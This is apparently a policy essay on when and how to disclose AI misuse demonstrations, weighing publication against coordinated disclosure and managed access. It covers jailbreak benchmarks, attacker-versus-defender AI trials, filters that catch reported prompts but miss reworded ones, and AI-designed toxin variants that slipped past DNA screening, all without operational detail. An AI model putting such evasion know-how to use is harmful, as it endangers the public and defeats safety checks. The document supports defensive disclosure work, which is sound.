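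The same questions apply to defenders, along with three more: how many people will start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. These factors favour defenders in software, because programmers can often write a fix in weeks and deliver it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. No software update can stop people from recognising each other by voice.

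They tentatively conclude that publication harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases, and that this happens more often in AI than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which could still justify publishing.

Shevlane and Dafoe's argument needs one amendment, because they were writing before companies offered powerful chatbots as online services. They looked for the fix mainly in society or in the victim's systems, but a company that runs a hosted model can also change the model for all its users at once. Demonstrations on hosted models therefore resemble software flaws more than Shevlane and Dafoe's examples do, at least if the company has a safeguard that works, whereas those on open-weight models resemble the telephone fraud.

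### A break-even test

These factors can be turned into a rough calculation. Suppose that without publication attackers use a technique *a* times a day, until a fix stops them after *T₀* days. With publication they use it *b* times a day and the fix comes after *T₁* days. The number of attacks is *aT₀* without publication and *bT₁* with it, so publishing lowers harm only when *bT₁* < *aT₀*, which is the same as:

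*b*/*a* < *T₀*/*T₁*

Publishing a demonstration reduces the total number of attacks before the fix only if it speeds up the fix by a larger factor than it multiplies the attacks. This test needs only those two factors, so outsiders can use it even though they rarely know how many attacks are happening.

Suppose a company would take 180 days to fix a flaw if nobody pointed it out. If a researcher publishes a demonstration, the company is embarrassed into fixing the flaw in 45 days, but attacks triple. If the researcher reports the flaw privately instead, the company fixes it in 60 days.

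| Choice | Attacks per day | Days until the fix | Total attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | *a* | 180 | 180*a* |
| Publish at once | 3*a* | 45 | 135*a* |
| Report privately | *a* | 60 | 60*a* |

Publishing leads to fewer attacks overall than silence, because the fix comes four times as fast and the rate of attacks only triples. But it leads to far more attacks than a private report. The fix takes only a third longer after a private report than after publication (60/45 is 1.33), so publication could raise the rate of attacks by no more than a third and still be the better choice. Researchers who defend publication by comparing it with silence have therefore chosen the easier comparison.

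The example also assumes that attackers know the technique from the start. Suppose instead that, without publication, they would discover it on day *D* and then use it at rate *a*. Silence then leads to *a*(180 − *D*) in harm, which is more than the 135*a* from publishing only if *D* is less than 45. If attackers would have needed longer than 45 days to find the technique, publishing did more harm than saying nothing. What attackers already know therefore matters a great deal, and a vague assurance that they "would have found it eventually" isn't enough to justify publishing.

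With an open-weight model, the maker can't fix the copies people have already downloaded, so *T₁* equals *T₀* and the test reduces to *b* < *a*. Any increase in attacks then makes publication harmful, unless publication also prompts other people to improve their defences enough to compensate, for example with email filters or monitoring of sensitive files. If attacks triple, those defences have to cut the average harm per attack by more than two thirds.

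The formula leaves out several things that can change the answer:

- Attacks differ in severity. Multiplying each side by the average harm per attack corrects for this when the harms are moderate. It gives little guidance when one success could kill thousands, because the result then depends on a tiny probability that nobody can estimate well.
- A fix may not hold. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 test intervals in which an AI defender had stopped the original attack, and another attack succeeded in 92 of them.
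- The average wait matters more than the typical one. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, cites a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 for fixing flaws that attackers are already using. Harm accumulates every day, so the mean belongs in the formula, and a few very slow fixes can dominate it.
- A technique may work on other companies' models. One company's fix ends the attacks on its own product, while the publication keeps helping people who attack the rest.
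- Some benefits have nothing to do with this flaw. A demonstration may lead to a better law or persuade other companies to test for the same problem.

### What happened when exploit code became public

Nobody has good measurements of *b*/*a* for AI misuse. The closest substitute is data from ordinary software, where researchers publish *exploit code* (working programs that take advantage of a flaw) and security firms record attacks.

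The largest body of evidence is *Prioritization to Prediction*, a series by the research firm Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first. The series includes *Vol. 1* (2018), *Vol. 6* (2020) and *Volume 7* (2021).

| Volume | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Volume 1 | 94,597 flaws | Attackers were 7 times as likely to exploit a flaw if exploit code existed, and detected attacks rose fivefold when the code came out |
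| Volume 6 | 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had exploited | Attackers were ahead of defenders for about 9 of 15 months, and for 12 of 15 if exploit code came before the fix |
| Volume 7 | Almost 60,000 flaws; fixing records from nearly 500 organisations | Attacks came 98 days earlier on average if exploit code preceded the fix, and exploited flaws with public code had nearly 15 times the attack activity |

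The percentages in Volume 7 are roughly consistent with the sevenfold figure. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of flaws, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. So attackers exploited about 20% of flaws with public code and 2.6% of those without, a ratio of nearly eight. But the connection is loose, since four in five flaws with public code had no recorded attacks and about two thirds of the exploited flaws had no known public code.

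*Exploit Prediction Scoring System* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) also reports a low base rate. Of the 25,159 flaws studied, attackers used only a few percent in the first year. The paper's system, EPSS, estimates which flaws attackers will use. Exploit code can help predict attacks whether or not it causes them, so even an accurate forecast doesn't show whether it does.

Cyentia and Kenna went further and announced that they had ruled out every other explanation for the earlier attacks, although they had tested only two. One was that early exploit code makes organisations fix their systems sooner, but organisations took 63 days on average when the code came before the patch, compared with 53 when the patch came first. The other was that exploit code only helps defenders notice attacks that were already happening, but detection rules also came out more slowly when the code came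 before the patch.

Those results are useful, but at least two other explanations fit them. Researchers and criminals both prefer serious flaws in popular software, so exploit code and attacks would be correlated even if no criminal ever read the code. Attacks can also lead to exploit code, because people sometimes write and publish it after seeing a flaw under attack. Kenna also paid for the research, and its business depended on predicting attacks.

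Cyentia and Kenna's finding on fixing times is also narrower than they suggest. They treat it as evidence against the idea that publication makes software makers release fixes sooner, but they measured how quickly customers installed those fixes.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) gets closer to the effect of publication itself by comparing flaws disclosed in full to everyone with flaws disclosed in a limited way. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more targets, and the risk of a first attack was higher. People don't choose between the two kinds of disclosure at random, so some doubt remains about the cause, but the effect is in the same direction as the one Cyentia and Kenna found.

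Poor record-keeping can create a false link between exploit code and attacks. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reports that 2,225 of the 5,620 "exploitation" records in its first measurement, or 40%, were entries from an archive of published exploit code, which the software had counted as attacks. Correcting this error reduced the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86.

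Mosk counted exploit code as the supply of attack technology and, separately, recorded attacks as its use. Mosk studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected large US firms early access to a model that finds software flaws. These firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese firms without access. Yet the number that attackers exploited didn't change relative to other large firms, and the share exploited appears to have fallen. Mosk calls the fall suggestive because the analysis covers only thirteen firms with access. The analysis does show that disclosing many more flaws need not bring many more attacks. But these were mostly flaws in the firms' own products, which the firms were in a position to fix, so the case is very different from an outsider publishing an attack that the maker can't stop.

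Mosk's figures also show that 57% of the exploited flaws in these firms' products were already under attack on the day of disclosure. Publication can't have started those attacks, though it can spread them.

Together, the studies make it likely that publishing exploit code increases attacks, but nobody has established by how much. Even an effect much smaller than the fifteenfold difference in Volume 7 would matter. If flaws with public code would have drawn five times as many attacks anyway, because they are more serious or more widespread, publication would still have tripled the attacks, as in the worked example.

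### Three premises in defence of publishing

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) give a clear version of the usual case for publishing a demonstration. They studied AI search services, which answer questions from web pages and cite them. They invented a concept, posted about it on ordinary public websites, and found that 8 of 10 services cited the posts within seven days. The researchers then paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The firm put up 13 posts, and within an hour one service, Doubao, was citing them.

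Liu and colleagues accept that manipulators could use their work, and justify publication with three premises:

1. People already sell this kind of manipulation.
2. The measurements help defenders more than manipulators, who can already buy or observe what they need to know.
3. Withholding them would leave researchers, companies and policymakers unable to judge how serious the problem is.

There is fairly good evidence that people already sell this capability. Liu and colleagues list 13 firms that advertise services for getting clients into AI answers, and the $14 purchase shows that a person with no skill can buy one. Arguments that attackers already have a capability often rely on the most capable attackers, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn against treating them as proof that everyone has the knowledge. The evidence here avoids that weakness because a cheap service extends the capability to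 almost everyone.

However, the team confirmed only one sale and one citation on one service, and much of what the firms advertise is ordinary marketing. Buying a result also doesn't teach the buyer how to produce it. Publishing a detailed method could still enable new sellers, or help someone whom a marketing firm would turn away.

The claim that defenders gain more is the weakest in this case, because defenders gain from a measurement only when they can act on it. Liu and colleagues suggest defences, such as drawing on a wider range of sources and watching for sudden bursts of similar posts, but say these are untested. None of the services' replies amounts to a fix, though six of the ten encouragingly said the findings would inform future improvements.

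Other research shows that the claim can be true. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns public exploit code into rules for spotting the same attack in a company's records. Its rules found attacks on 43 of 45 flaws. For 33 of those flaws, exploit code was public a median of 22 days before anyone published a detection rule, so a tool like this could shorten the delay. Most of the rules only flag suspicious requests for an analyst to check, but for 12 flaws they recognised the attack itself. Defenders could get the same benefit from code sent to them privately, so the result supports sharing exploit code with defenders more strongly than it supports publishing it.

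AI tools also don't reliably favour defenders. Heldt and colleagues scored AI systems at attacking and repairing software in five test environments whose flaws weren't public. Repair scores were higher in two environments, and attack scores were higher in the other three. The comparison is rough because the scores measure different tasks, but it gives no general reason to expect defenders to have an advantage when both sides have the same information.

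The last premise, that withholding would leave everyone blind, assumes that the only choices are to publish everything or nothing. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to all ten services and published the measurements, but withheld the templates and tools that would have made manipulation easier. The premise strongly supports releasing the measurements, because many of the people who could help, including the websites that host the posts, aren't customers or partners of any one AI company, and a private report would never reach them all. It doesn't support releasing the tools, since a policymaker can judge the size of a problem without a program that causes it.

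The premises are also hard to reconcile, because the more widely an attack is known, the less publishing it can help attackers, but the less it can teach defenders. To support all three, a researcher has to show that attackers know something that defenders don't. Evidence that the attack is on sale shows only that attackers know about it. The companies' replies would show that defenders didn't if they confirmed that the findings were new to the companies, but an acknowledgement alone doesn't confirm this.

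The argument predates AI search. Shevlane and Dafoe report that Grover's makers defended its release in much the same way in 2019. They reasoned that malicious people could easily build such a model themselves, that defenders needed to study it, and that secrecy does not protect anyone for long. These factual claims can be true of one demonstration and false of another, so a researcher has to establish them for each demonstration.

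### The toxic molecules of 2022

A harder case is *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), in which Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins described an exercise at a small drug-discovery company. The company's model proposed new molecules and normally avoided toxic ones. For a conference on the security implications of new technology, the researchers had it look for toxic ones instead. In under six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and unknown molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers made none of the molecules, and they published the finding without disclosing them.

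Of the four parts, the researchers released the idea, the proof and an outline of the method. They were right to withhold the molecules, since readers don't need a list of poisons to understand that a model can produce one. But this protected less than it seems to, because anyone with a similar model and the skill to run it could reproduce the result in six hours. The researchers acknowledged this, writing that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

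A novice could do nothing with a list of predicted molecules, because making a nerve agent takes skill, equipment and ingredients that governments control. A state with a weapons programme already employs chemists who could have thought of using AI to find toxic molecules. The people to worry about are in between, such as a group that has a trained chemist but has not thought of using AI. The published idea had some value to them, though known agents were already deadly enough, and a predicted poison may turn out to be harmless or impossible to make.

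The break-even test goes against publication. There was no known misuse, so *a* was close to zero, and no company could fix every chemistry model. On those assumptions, even one attack inspired by the article would make publishing the worse choice. The case for publishing rests on benefits the formula leaves out. Many people who build such models had never considered that the models could be used to develop weapons, and they couldn't restrict access to their software or train their students to notice the danger until somebody told them.

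A private warning works for a flaw in one company's product, but this one had to reach a whole profession, spread across companies and universities that no one had a list of, and it would soon have become public anyway. Publishing the finding is defensible partly for that reason, but mainly because the idea was simple and the hard part of making a chemical weapon was in other steps. The same argument would have failed if the withheld part had been the only obstacle between a reader and a working weapon.

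### How much novelty attackers need

Recent attacks suggest that many criminals have little use for the new discoveries on which discussions of publication tend to concentrate. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026) recounts in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses that organisations should have repaired earlier. They used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a language model plan and run an attack. Security professionals had designed these programs to test their clients' defences.

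An analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike described to Johnson an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target, asked the model for a way in, and gave almost no other instructions. Within 90 minutes the model had found and exploited a well-known type of flaw.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC said the tools add no new capability but give attackers "an uplift in capability". These statements are compatible. The tools don't make new kinds of attack possible, but they search more thoroughly than a person, work faster and cost little, so the same attacker can do much more. Almost all the uplift from publication comes from the tool itself rather than the idea behind it.

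The NCSC gave no count of attacks, and it noted that the frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, so some of the rise may reflect attacks that are easier to notice.

Artex, a tool that automates cyberattacks, shows that an attack tool can keep spreading after its developer withdraws it. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the developer released Artex on GitHub in August 2026, then denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and took it down. The FBI warned in November that copies, altered versions and a commercial edition were still spreading, and that people with minimal technical skill could use them. The FBI text reprinted in *FBI warning* (JC Post, 2026) links Artex to attacks that include thefts of personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

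Withdrawing Artex did little to stop its spread. ThreatRoundup (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the takedown. Researchers and legitimate testers ran some of these, so the figure isn't a count of attackers. But it shows that a developer can't take back a published tool, just as the maker of an open-weight model can't take back the weights.

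Together, Artex and the five other tools the NCSC named gave attackers a great deal. Each of the six developers could still argue that the publication uplift from its own tool was small, because the other tools would have served attackers just as well. Shevlane and Dafoe had this situation in mind when they told researchers to ignore what rivals were about to publish and choose a rule for the whole field.

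The balance between tools and discoveries may not last. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had no planted flaw, shortly before the NCSC issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December. If attackers obtain models like these, they will discover more techniques without reading published papers. Publication will then add less to what they can do, but companies will also have less time to act on private reports before attackers find the same techniques.

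## How much to disclose, to whom and when

Someone who has built a misuse demonstration has to decide who will learn about it, how much they will learn, and when. Most of the choices fall under one of four regimes:

| Regime | Who gets the details | When |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Everyone | At once |
| Coordinated disclosure | The affected company, then the public | The public waits for a fix or an agreed deadline |
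| Managed access | Vetted people, while everyone else gets only the finding | When the finding comes out |
| Silence | Nobody outside the team | Never |

Researchers can combine coordinated disclosure, which mainly governs when findings are released, with managed access, which governs who can see them. For example, a team can report a problem privately to the company, wait for a fix, and then publish with the sensitive data restricted. A researcher who tells the company but never publishes is somewhere between coordinated disclosure and silence.

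The security technologist Bruce Schneier defended full disclosure in a 2007 essay. He argued that a software company treats a secret flaw as a public-relations problem, because attacks mostly hurt its customers, and that publicity gives it a reason to fix the flaw. He added that secrecy stops customers from judging their own risk, while criminals may already know about the flaw. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) supports the claim about publicity. It estimated that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

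Supporters of coordinated disclosure reply that a credible threat of publication creates much of the same pressure without first giving attackers the details. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, add that coordinated disclosure protects the people who report flaws, since following the procedure helps them show good faith and avoid legal conflict.

The case for managed access comes mostly from biology. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues that vetting users makes misuse less likely and provides a basis for overseeing what they do. NTI was writing about tools, but the same reasoning applies to findings. A custodian who knows who has the data can question them later, which isn't possible once the data is posted on a website.

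*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (Eric Rescorla, 2005) comes close to arguing that researchers should stay silent about the flaws they find. If a product has many flaws and attackers rarely find the same ones as researchers, announcing a flaw endangers everyone who is slow to install the patch and barely reduces the number left for attackers to find. The argument is better than it sounds, but it depends on rediscovery being rare.

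### From mailing lists to deadlines

Carnegie Mellon University set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in 1988, after a self-spreading program disabled much of the early internet. Researchers could report software flaws to it, and it passed the reports on to the makers. Some makers did nothing for months or years. In 1993 frustrated researchers started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people posted full details of flaws. Makers objected that this helped criminals, and in 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy".

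Deadlines were the compromise. CERT/CC's policy is to publish 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists, with exceptions for unusual cases. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has used 90 days since 2014. Its rules since 2021 distinguish three situations:

| Situation | When Project Zero publishes the technical details |
|---|---|
| The maker has not fixed the flaw after 90 days | Day 90 |
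| The maker fixes it within 90 days | 30 days after the fix |
| Attackers are already using it | Day 7 if there is no fix, or 30 days after a fix that meets the deadline |

A maker that has nearly finished a fix can ask for a short extension. The 30 days after a fix give customers time to install it. In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, within about a week of each report, the company, the product and the deadline, but no details of the flaw.

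### What breaks when the flaw is in a model

A software patch usually corrects an identifiable mistake in the code. To fix a flaw in an AI model, a company may have to retrain the model, change its design or redefine its purpose, as Cattell and colleagues point out. It may also add a filter within a day that blocks the reported prompts but not reworded versions. With either response, it is unclear when the flaw is fixed and the disclosure period can end.

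The right time to disclose can be unclear even for ordinary software. Heldt and colleagues set AI attackers against AI defenders in repeated rounds. The defender changed the program's code in 117 rounds, and the attacker, which could read the change, won 115 of them. This count exaggerates the attacker's strength, because a repair that broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker. The researchers also reviewed only five rounds in detail. Still, a company that has blocked the original demonstration should expect variations on it to work.

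Results also vary between runs. Cattell and colleagues compare such a system to a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some emails. A report of one missed email is nearly worthless, but a report of an easy way to get any email through is valuable. Some outputs are unacceptable even once, though, and nobody has a general rule for deciding which. A report therefore needs to give the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. It also needs the date and the exact product, because companies change hosted models without telling users, and the researcher may then be unable to reproduce the problem.

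Many models can share one flaw, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so the researcher has to contact each company separately. Each extra recipient adds to the risk of a leak. If each of *n* recipients independently leaks with probability *q*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. At *q* = 1%, the risk is 5% with five companies and 39% with fifty. The companies also need a common deadline, since the first to announce a fix will alert attackers to the flaw in the others' models.

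The maker of an open-weight model can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so delaying publication by 90 days is useful only if someone else can build a defence in that time.

The hardest cases involve no bug; Ransomware 3.0, for example, used no jailbreak. A model that can write encryption code for a backup program can also write it for an extortionist, and removing that ability would hurt honest programmers. The best response may be to monitor accounts or warn the people who defend the targets. A disclosure policy written for software bugs may have no category for such a report.

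### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Cattell and colleagues propose a procedure built for these difficulties, which they call *coordinated flaw disclosure*. Software security relies on one general definition of a vulnerability. They would instead judge each AI system against its own published documentation, or "card", which states what the system is for (its intent) and which problems the company does not expect to fix within a year (exclusions from its scope). A flaw is then unexpected behaviour outside that intent and scope. The procedure has four steps:

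1. The reporter submits inputs and outputs and explains how they contradict the card.
2. The company checks the evidence. It can reject a report because the examples don't show what the reporter says, because the behaviour is out of scope, or because the sample is biased.
3. The reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine company data that is too sensitive for the reporter to see.
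4. After accepting a report, the company keeps the examples and reruns them periodically, in case a later version brings the flaw back.

The appeal is the most useful part. When a software company rejects a report, the researcher's only recourse is usually to publish the attack and let others try it. With a hosted model, the company may be the only party able to verify the problem, so someone outside the company should also be able to judge the report.

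The card is a weaker basis for judging misuse. If a developer writes in it that the model has no protections, helping with an attack is documented behaviour and so isn't a flaw under this definition. It would be one under Longpre and colleagues' broader definition, which includes violations of unstated policies. Cattell and colleagues partly deal with this through a "common use" clause, which adds an unplanned use to the card once enough people have adopted it. That works for a chatbot that people start consulting about their health, but a misuse that three people attempt would never reach the threshold, even if one success could kill thousands. The clause would therefore need a second test based on severity.

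*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) focuses on getting reports to the right people. It recommends standard flaw reports, with agreed rules of conduct for researchers; disclosure programmes at AI companies that accept a broad range of flaws and give legal protection; and a coordination centre that would distribute reports to every affected company. The centre is the natural way to handle flaws that affect several companies, because one body could set a common deadline and decide who needs the details.

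A central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 follow-up. Their reporting system stores nothing by default. They leave for future work whether the system leads to faster fixes.

### Microsoft and the disguised toxins

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI tools could disguise a toxin well enough to get it past the companies that make DNA to order, which compare each order with known dangerous sequences. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how he tested this with Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer, entirely on computers. They used open-source design models to generate thousands of variants of the poison ricin. The models changed the protein's chain of building blocks but kept its predicted shape and the parts that make it toxic. Two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience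 and Integrated DNA Technologies, then ran the variants through their screening, which did not detect them.

The two scientists now needed help from people who made screening software, and each person they told increased the risk of a leak. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes one of the tools, said they reasoned that anyone able to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to include. The group worked confidentially for ten months on the attack methods and the patches, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. The group delayed publication until the patches were in wide use, and the paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, about two years after the project began.

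*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the patches greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work as toxins. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Khan and Thorat, 2026) puts the detection rate after patching at 97%.

The remaining 3% matters because a computer can easily produce many variants, and about 30 of every 1,000 would get through. But an attacker without a copy of the screening software wouldn't know which 30, and each wrong guess would risk an alert. A published list of the missed sequences would remove that obstacle, which is the best reason for restricting the data. The attacker would also need a variant that works. Laboratory tests on harmless proteins, cited in the team's later paper, suggest that current design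 tools may not be able to change a protein enough to evade the patched software and still keep it working.

The case favoured coordinated disclosure because the DNA companies were few enough to contact, their software could be updated, and the researchers could test the updates. Nobody could recall the open-source design models, so the team strengthened a checkpoint later in the process. Other researchers who find a misuse of an open-weight model can look for a similar step that attackers would find hard to avoid. Ransomware may not have such a step, since its targets are millions of separately managed computers.

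Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi write in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that flaws in DNA screening also tend to affect several tools at once. An industry consortium has responded with data-sharing agreements modelled on those in computer security and is setting up a permanent group to coordinate disclosure. The next finding will be easier to keep confidential if the people who need to know about it have already agreed on the terms.

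### The fight over the data

The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to publish. Some wanted everything public so that the work could be reproduced and extended, while others wanted restraint. The Tech (2025), a newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague to reproduce. Horvitz was not surprised, and said that replication by bad actors was "the exact same thing we're trying to avoid".

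Managed access resolved the dispute. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the data and code in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the software itself. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides who gets access. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The rules allow IBBIS to release material once the danger has passed and provide for a successor if IBBIS closes. Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep the system running.

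Authors who make material "available on request" commonly change jobs and stop answering, a problem the endowment and the succession plan address. The drawbacks fall on applicants. A well-known laboratory will find it easier to prove its legitimacy than a student or a critic with no institution, and a confidentiality agreement could make it hard to publish the details of a mistake. Microsoft describes the vetting but doesn't say how many people have applied, how many the committee refused, or how long they waited.

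The team's next paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), shows why outsiders need this access. The team tested whether an attacker could avoid detection by ordering a disguised gene in short pieces. They cut 5,505 sequences into roughly 700,000 fragments. Two of the four patched tools still performed well on fragments of 50 DNA letters. Of the other two, one missed many fragments and the other raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

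These results are reassuring about variants that the tools already caught when whole, because the team tested only sequences that at least three of the four tools had flagged in the original study. The paper therefore provides little evidence about the missing 3%, and only people IBBIS approves can investigate further. Several authors work for companies that make or use screening tools. They had the necessary expertise, but an independent check would be useful.

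### What papers hold back, and what that costs

AI researchers were withholding details before the toxin study. *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reported that an agent running on GPT-4 had exploited 13 of 15 flaws that were already public. The researchers told OpenAI before publishing and, at its request, left their prompts out of the paper but offered them to people who asked. The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that exploits for many of the flaws were available online and that the agent could search the web, so it might have found the attacks rather than worked them out. Full logs would have shown which it did, so withholding material left the central claim in dispute. The protection from withholding was also temporary, because AI systems now build working attacks on most publicly known flaws that researchers give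 them.

Two papers from 2026 withhold more but explain more carefully what they are doing:

| Work | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Heldt and colleagues, on attacking and repairing software | Anonymised results, and scripts that recalculate the tables | Target programs, attack instructions, repairs, full logs, and the types of flaw in the nonpublic programs |
| Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, on jailbreaks of eight open-weight models | Each model's overall result, results by type of harm for all models together, scoring rules, and the scoring system's error rates | The specific attacks, prompts and code, and each model's result for each type of harm |

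Readers of Heldt and colleagues' paper can check the arithmetic but can't rerun the experiments. The researchers withheld the necessary details because some of the software makers hadn't yet fixed the flaws. They were also concerned that future models might learn published solutions during training, so the test would then measure memory. Other researchers are invited to apply for access.

Maple and colleagues treated every publication decision as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. On weapons of mass harm, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than an average across all the models. On child sexual exploitation, they plan to publish results for individual models once they can attach reliable margins of error, because child-safety experts told them these results would help organisations that fight it.

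Maple and colleagues' own results show the drawback of withholding details. Jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% on average, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. The researchers suggest that these models may have been robust, may have failed to understand the altered prompts, or may have refused because they recognised the style of a jailbreak, or that the scoring may have been wrong. Someone who could read the prompts and answers might be able to tell which explanation is right. As part of the outside review so far, one member organisation has examined how the attacks were implemented. A hospital choosing between the eight models also can't find out which one is worst at refusing to help with a particular harm.

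Khan and Thorat describe a more one-sided disclosure. Researchers who tested BLAST, a standard program for comparing genetic sequences, published its false alarm rate but withheld the cases in which it had missed a dangerous sequence. Withholding them was understandable, but finding such misses is the main purpose of a security test. When individual cases are too dangerous to publish, researchers can often still report the number of misses and the number of attempts, which gives buyers a lot of information while helping attackers very little.

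### PHP2Shell and the length of deadlines

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws together called PHP2Shell. An attacker could use the flaws to run code on a web server without logging in. The Next Web reported that researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models. The researchers had reported the flaws privately, but word leaked before the fixes were released. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) recounts that many defenders feared attackers would use AI to build an exploit before then, and that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

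The security firm OffSeq ran decoy servers that could only record attempted attacks. According to its *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), the first request resembling an exploit arrived about 16 hours before the fix. Requests of another type began roughly two and a half hours after the fix, and in the first 48 hours OffSeq saw requests from nine addresses in all. Attacks later succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but by 26 October nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

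*PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world, which may be why the attacks stayed small. Their small scale therefore doesn't show that the defenders overreacted, and there is no comparison group of websites whose owners ignored the warning. The decoy data support a narrower conclusion, that a vulnerability may stay private for only hours after a leak.

The case also weakens the argument for silence. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of PHP maintainers had known about the bug for two years. However serious they thought it was at the time, their silence left the bug in place until somebody else found it.

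Rescorla's assumption that rediscovery is rare used to have some support. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of a private collection of exploits, estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws within a year. If rediscovery happens at a constant rate *λ* per day, the chance that someone else has found a flaw by day *t* is 1 − *e*^(−*λt*). The table compares RAND's rate with a hypothetical rate at which AI tools find half of all secret flaws within 90 days.

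| Time kept private | RAND's rate | Half found in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.1% | 5% |
| 45 days | 0.7% | 29% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 50% |
| 2 years | 11% | Over 99% |

At the old rate, a researcher could keep a flaw private for two years, about as long as the toxin team did, with only an 11% risk that someone else would find it. At the faster rate, the risk is about 50% after just 90 days. Nobody has measured the current rate, and it surely differs between a popular programming language and an obscure laboratory tool, but models that audit code cheaply must raise it.

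The argument for longer deadlines is that maintainers need time to fix flaws properly. Five days after PHP's emergency fix, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a related flaw that would not get an emergency patch. In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported that another flaw had reopened the same route. Small teams that receive many AI-generated reports will probably make more incomplete fixes if they have to hurry. But extra time helps only while attackers don't know about the flaw, and that is becoming harder to count on.

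Both arguments can be right because they concern different delays. Companies should shorten the time between receiving a report and taking the first protective measure. A company with a hosted model can often suspend a feature or add a temporary filter within days, then build something better. The delay between the fix and publishing technical details should depend on whether the fix has survived new attacks and reached the people who need it. A change to a hosted model reaches every user at once, so retesting is the main reason to wait. For software that customers install themselves, the 30 days Project Zero allows are still useful, but less so than before, because attackers can often use AI to work out the flaw from the patch.

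For an open-weight model there may be no fix to wait for, so the deadline should run from the day the researcher warns whoever can defend the targets, such as email providers or DNA companies, and should give them time to prepare. If nobody can prepare, waiting achieves little, and the decision depends on whether publishing would speed up defences more than it would increase attacks.

### Proof without a recipe

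When researchers withhold the details of a demonstration, readers have to take their word that it worked as described. Outside experts can reduce that problem by examining the evidence in private and reporting what they found. Maple and colleagues recommend this kind of independent review over relying on what developers say about themselves.

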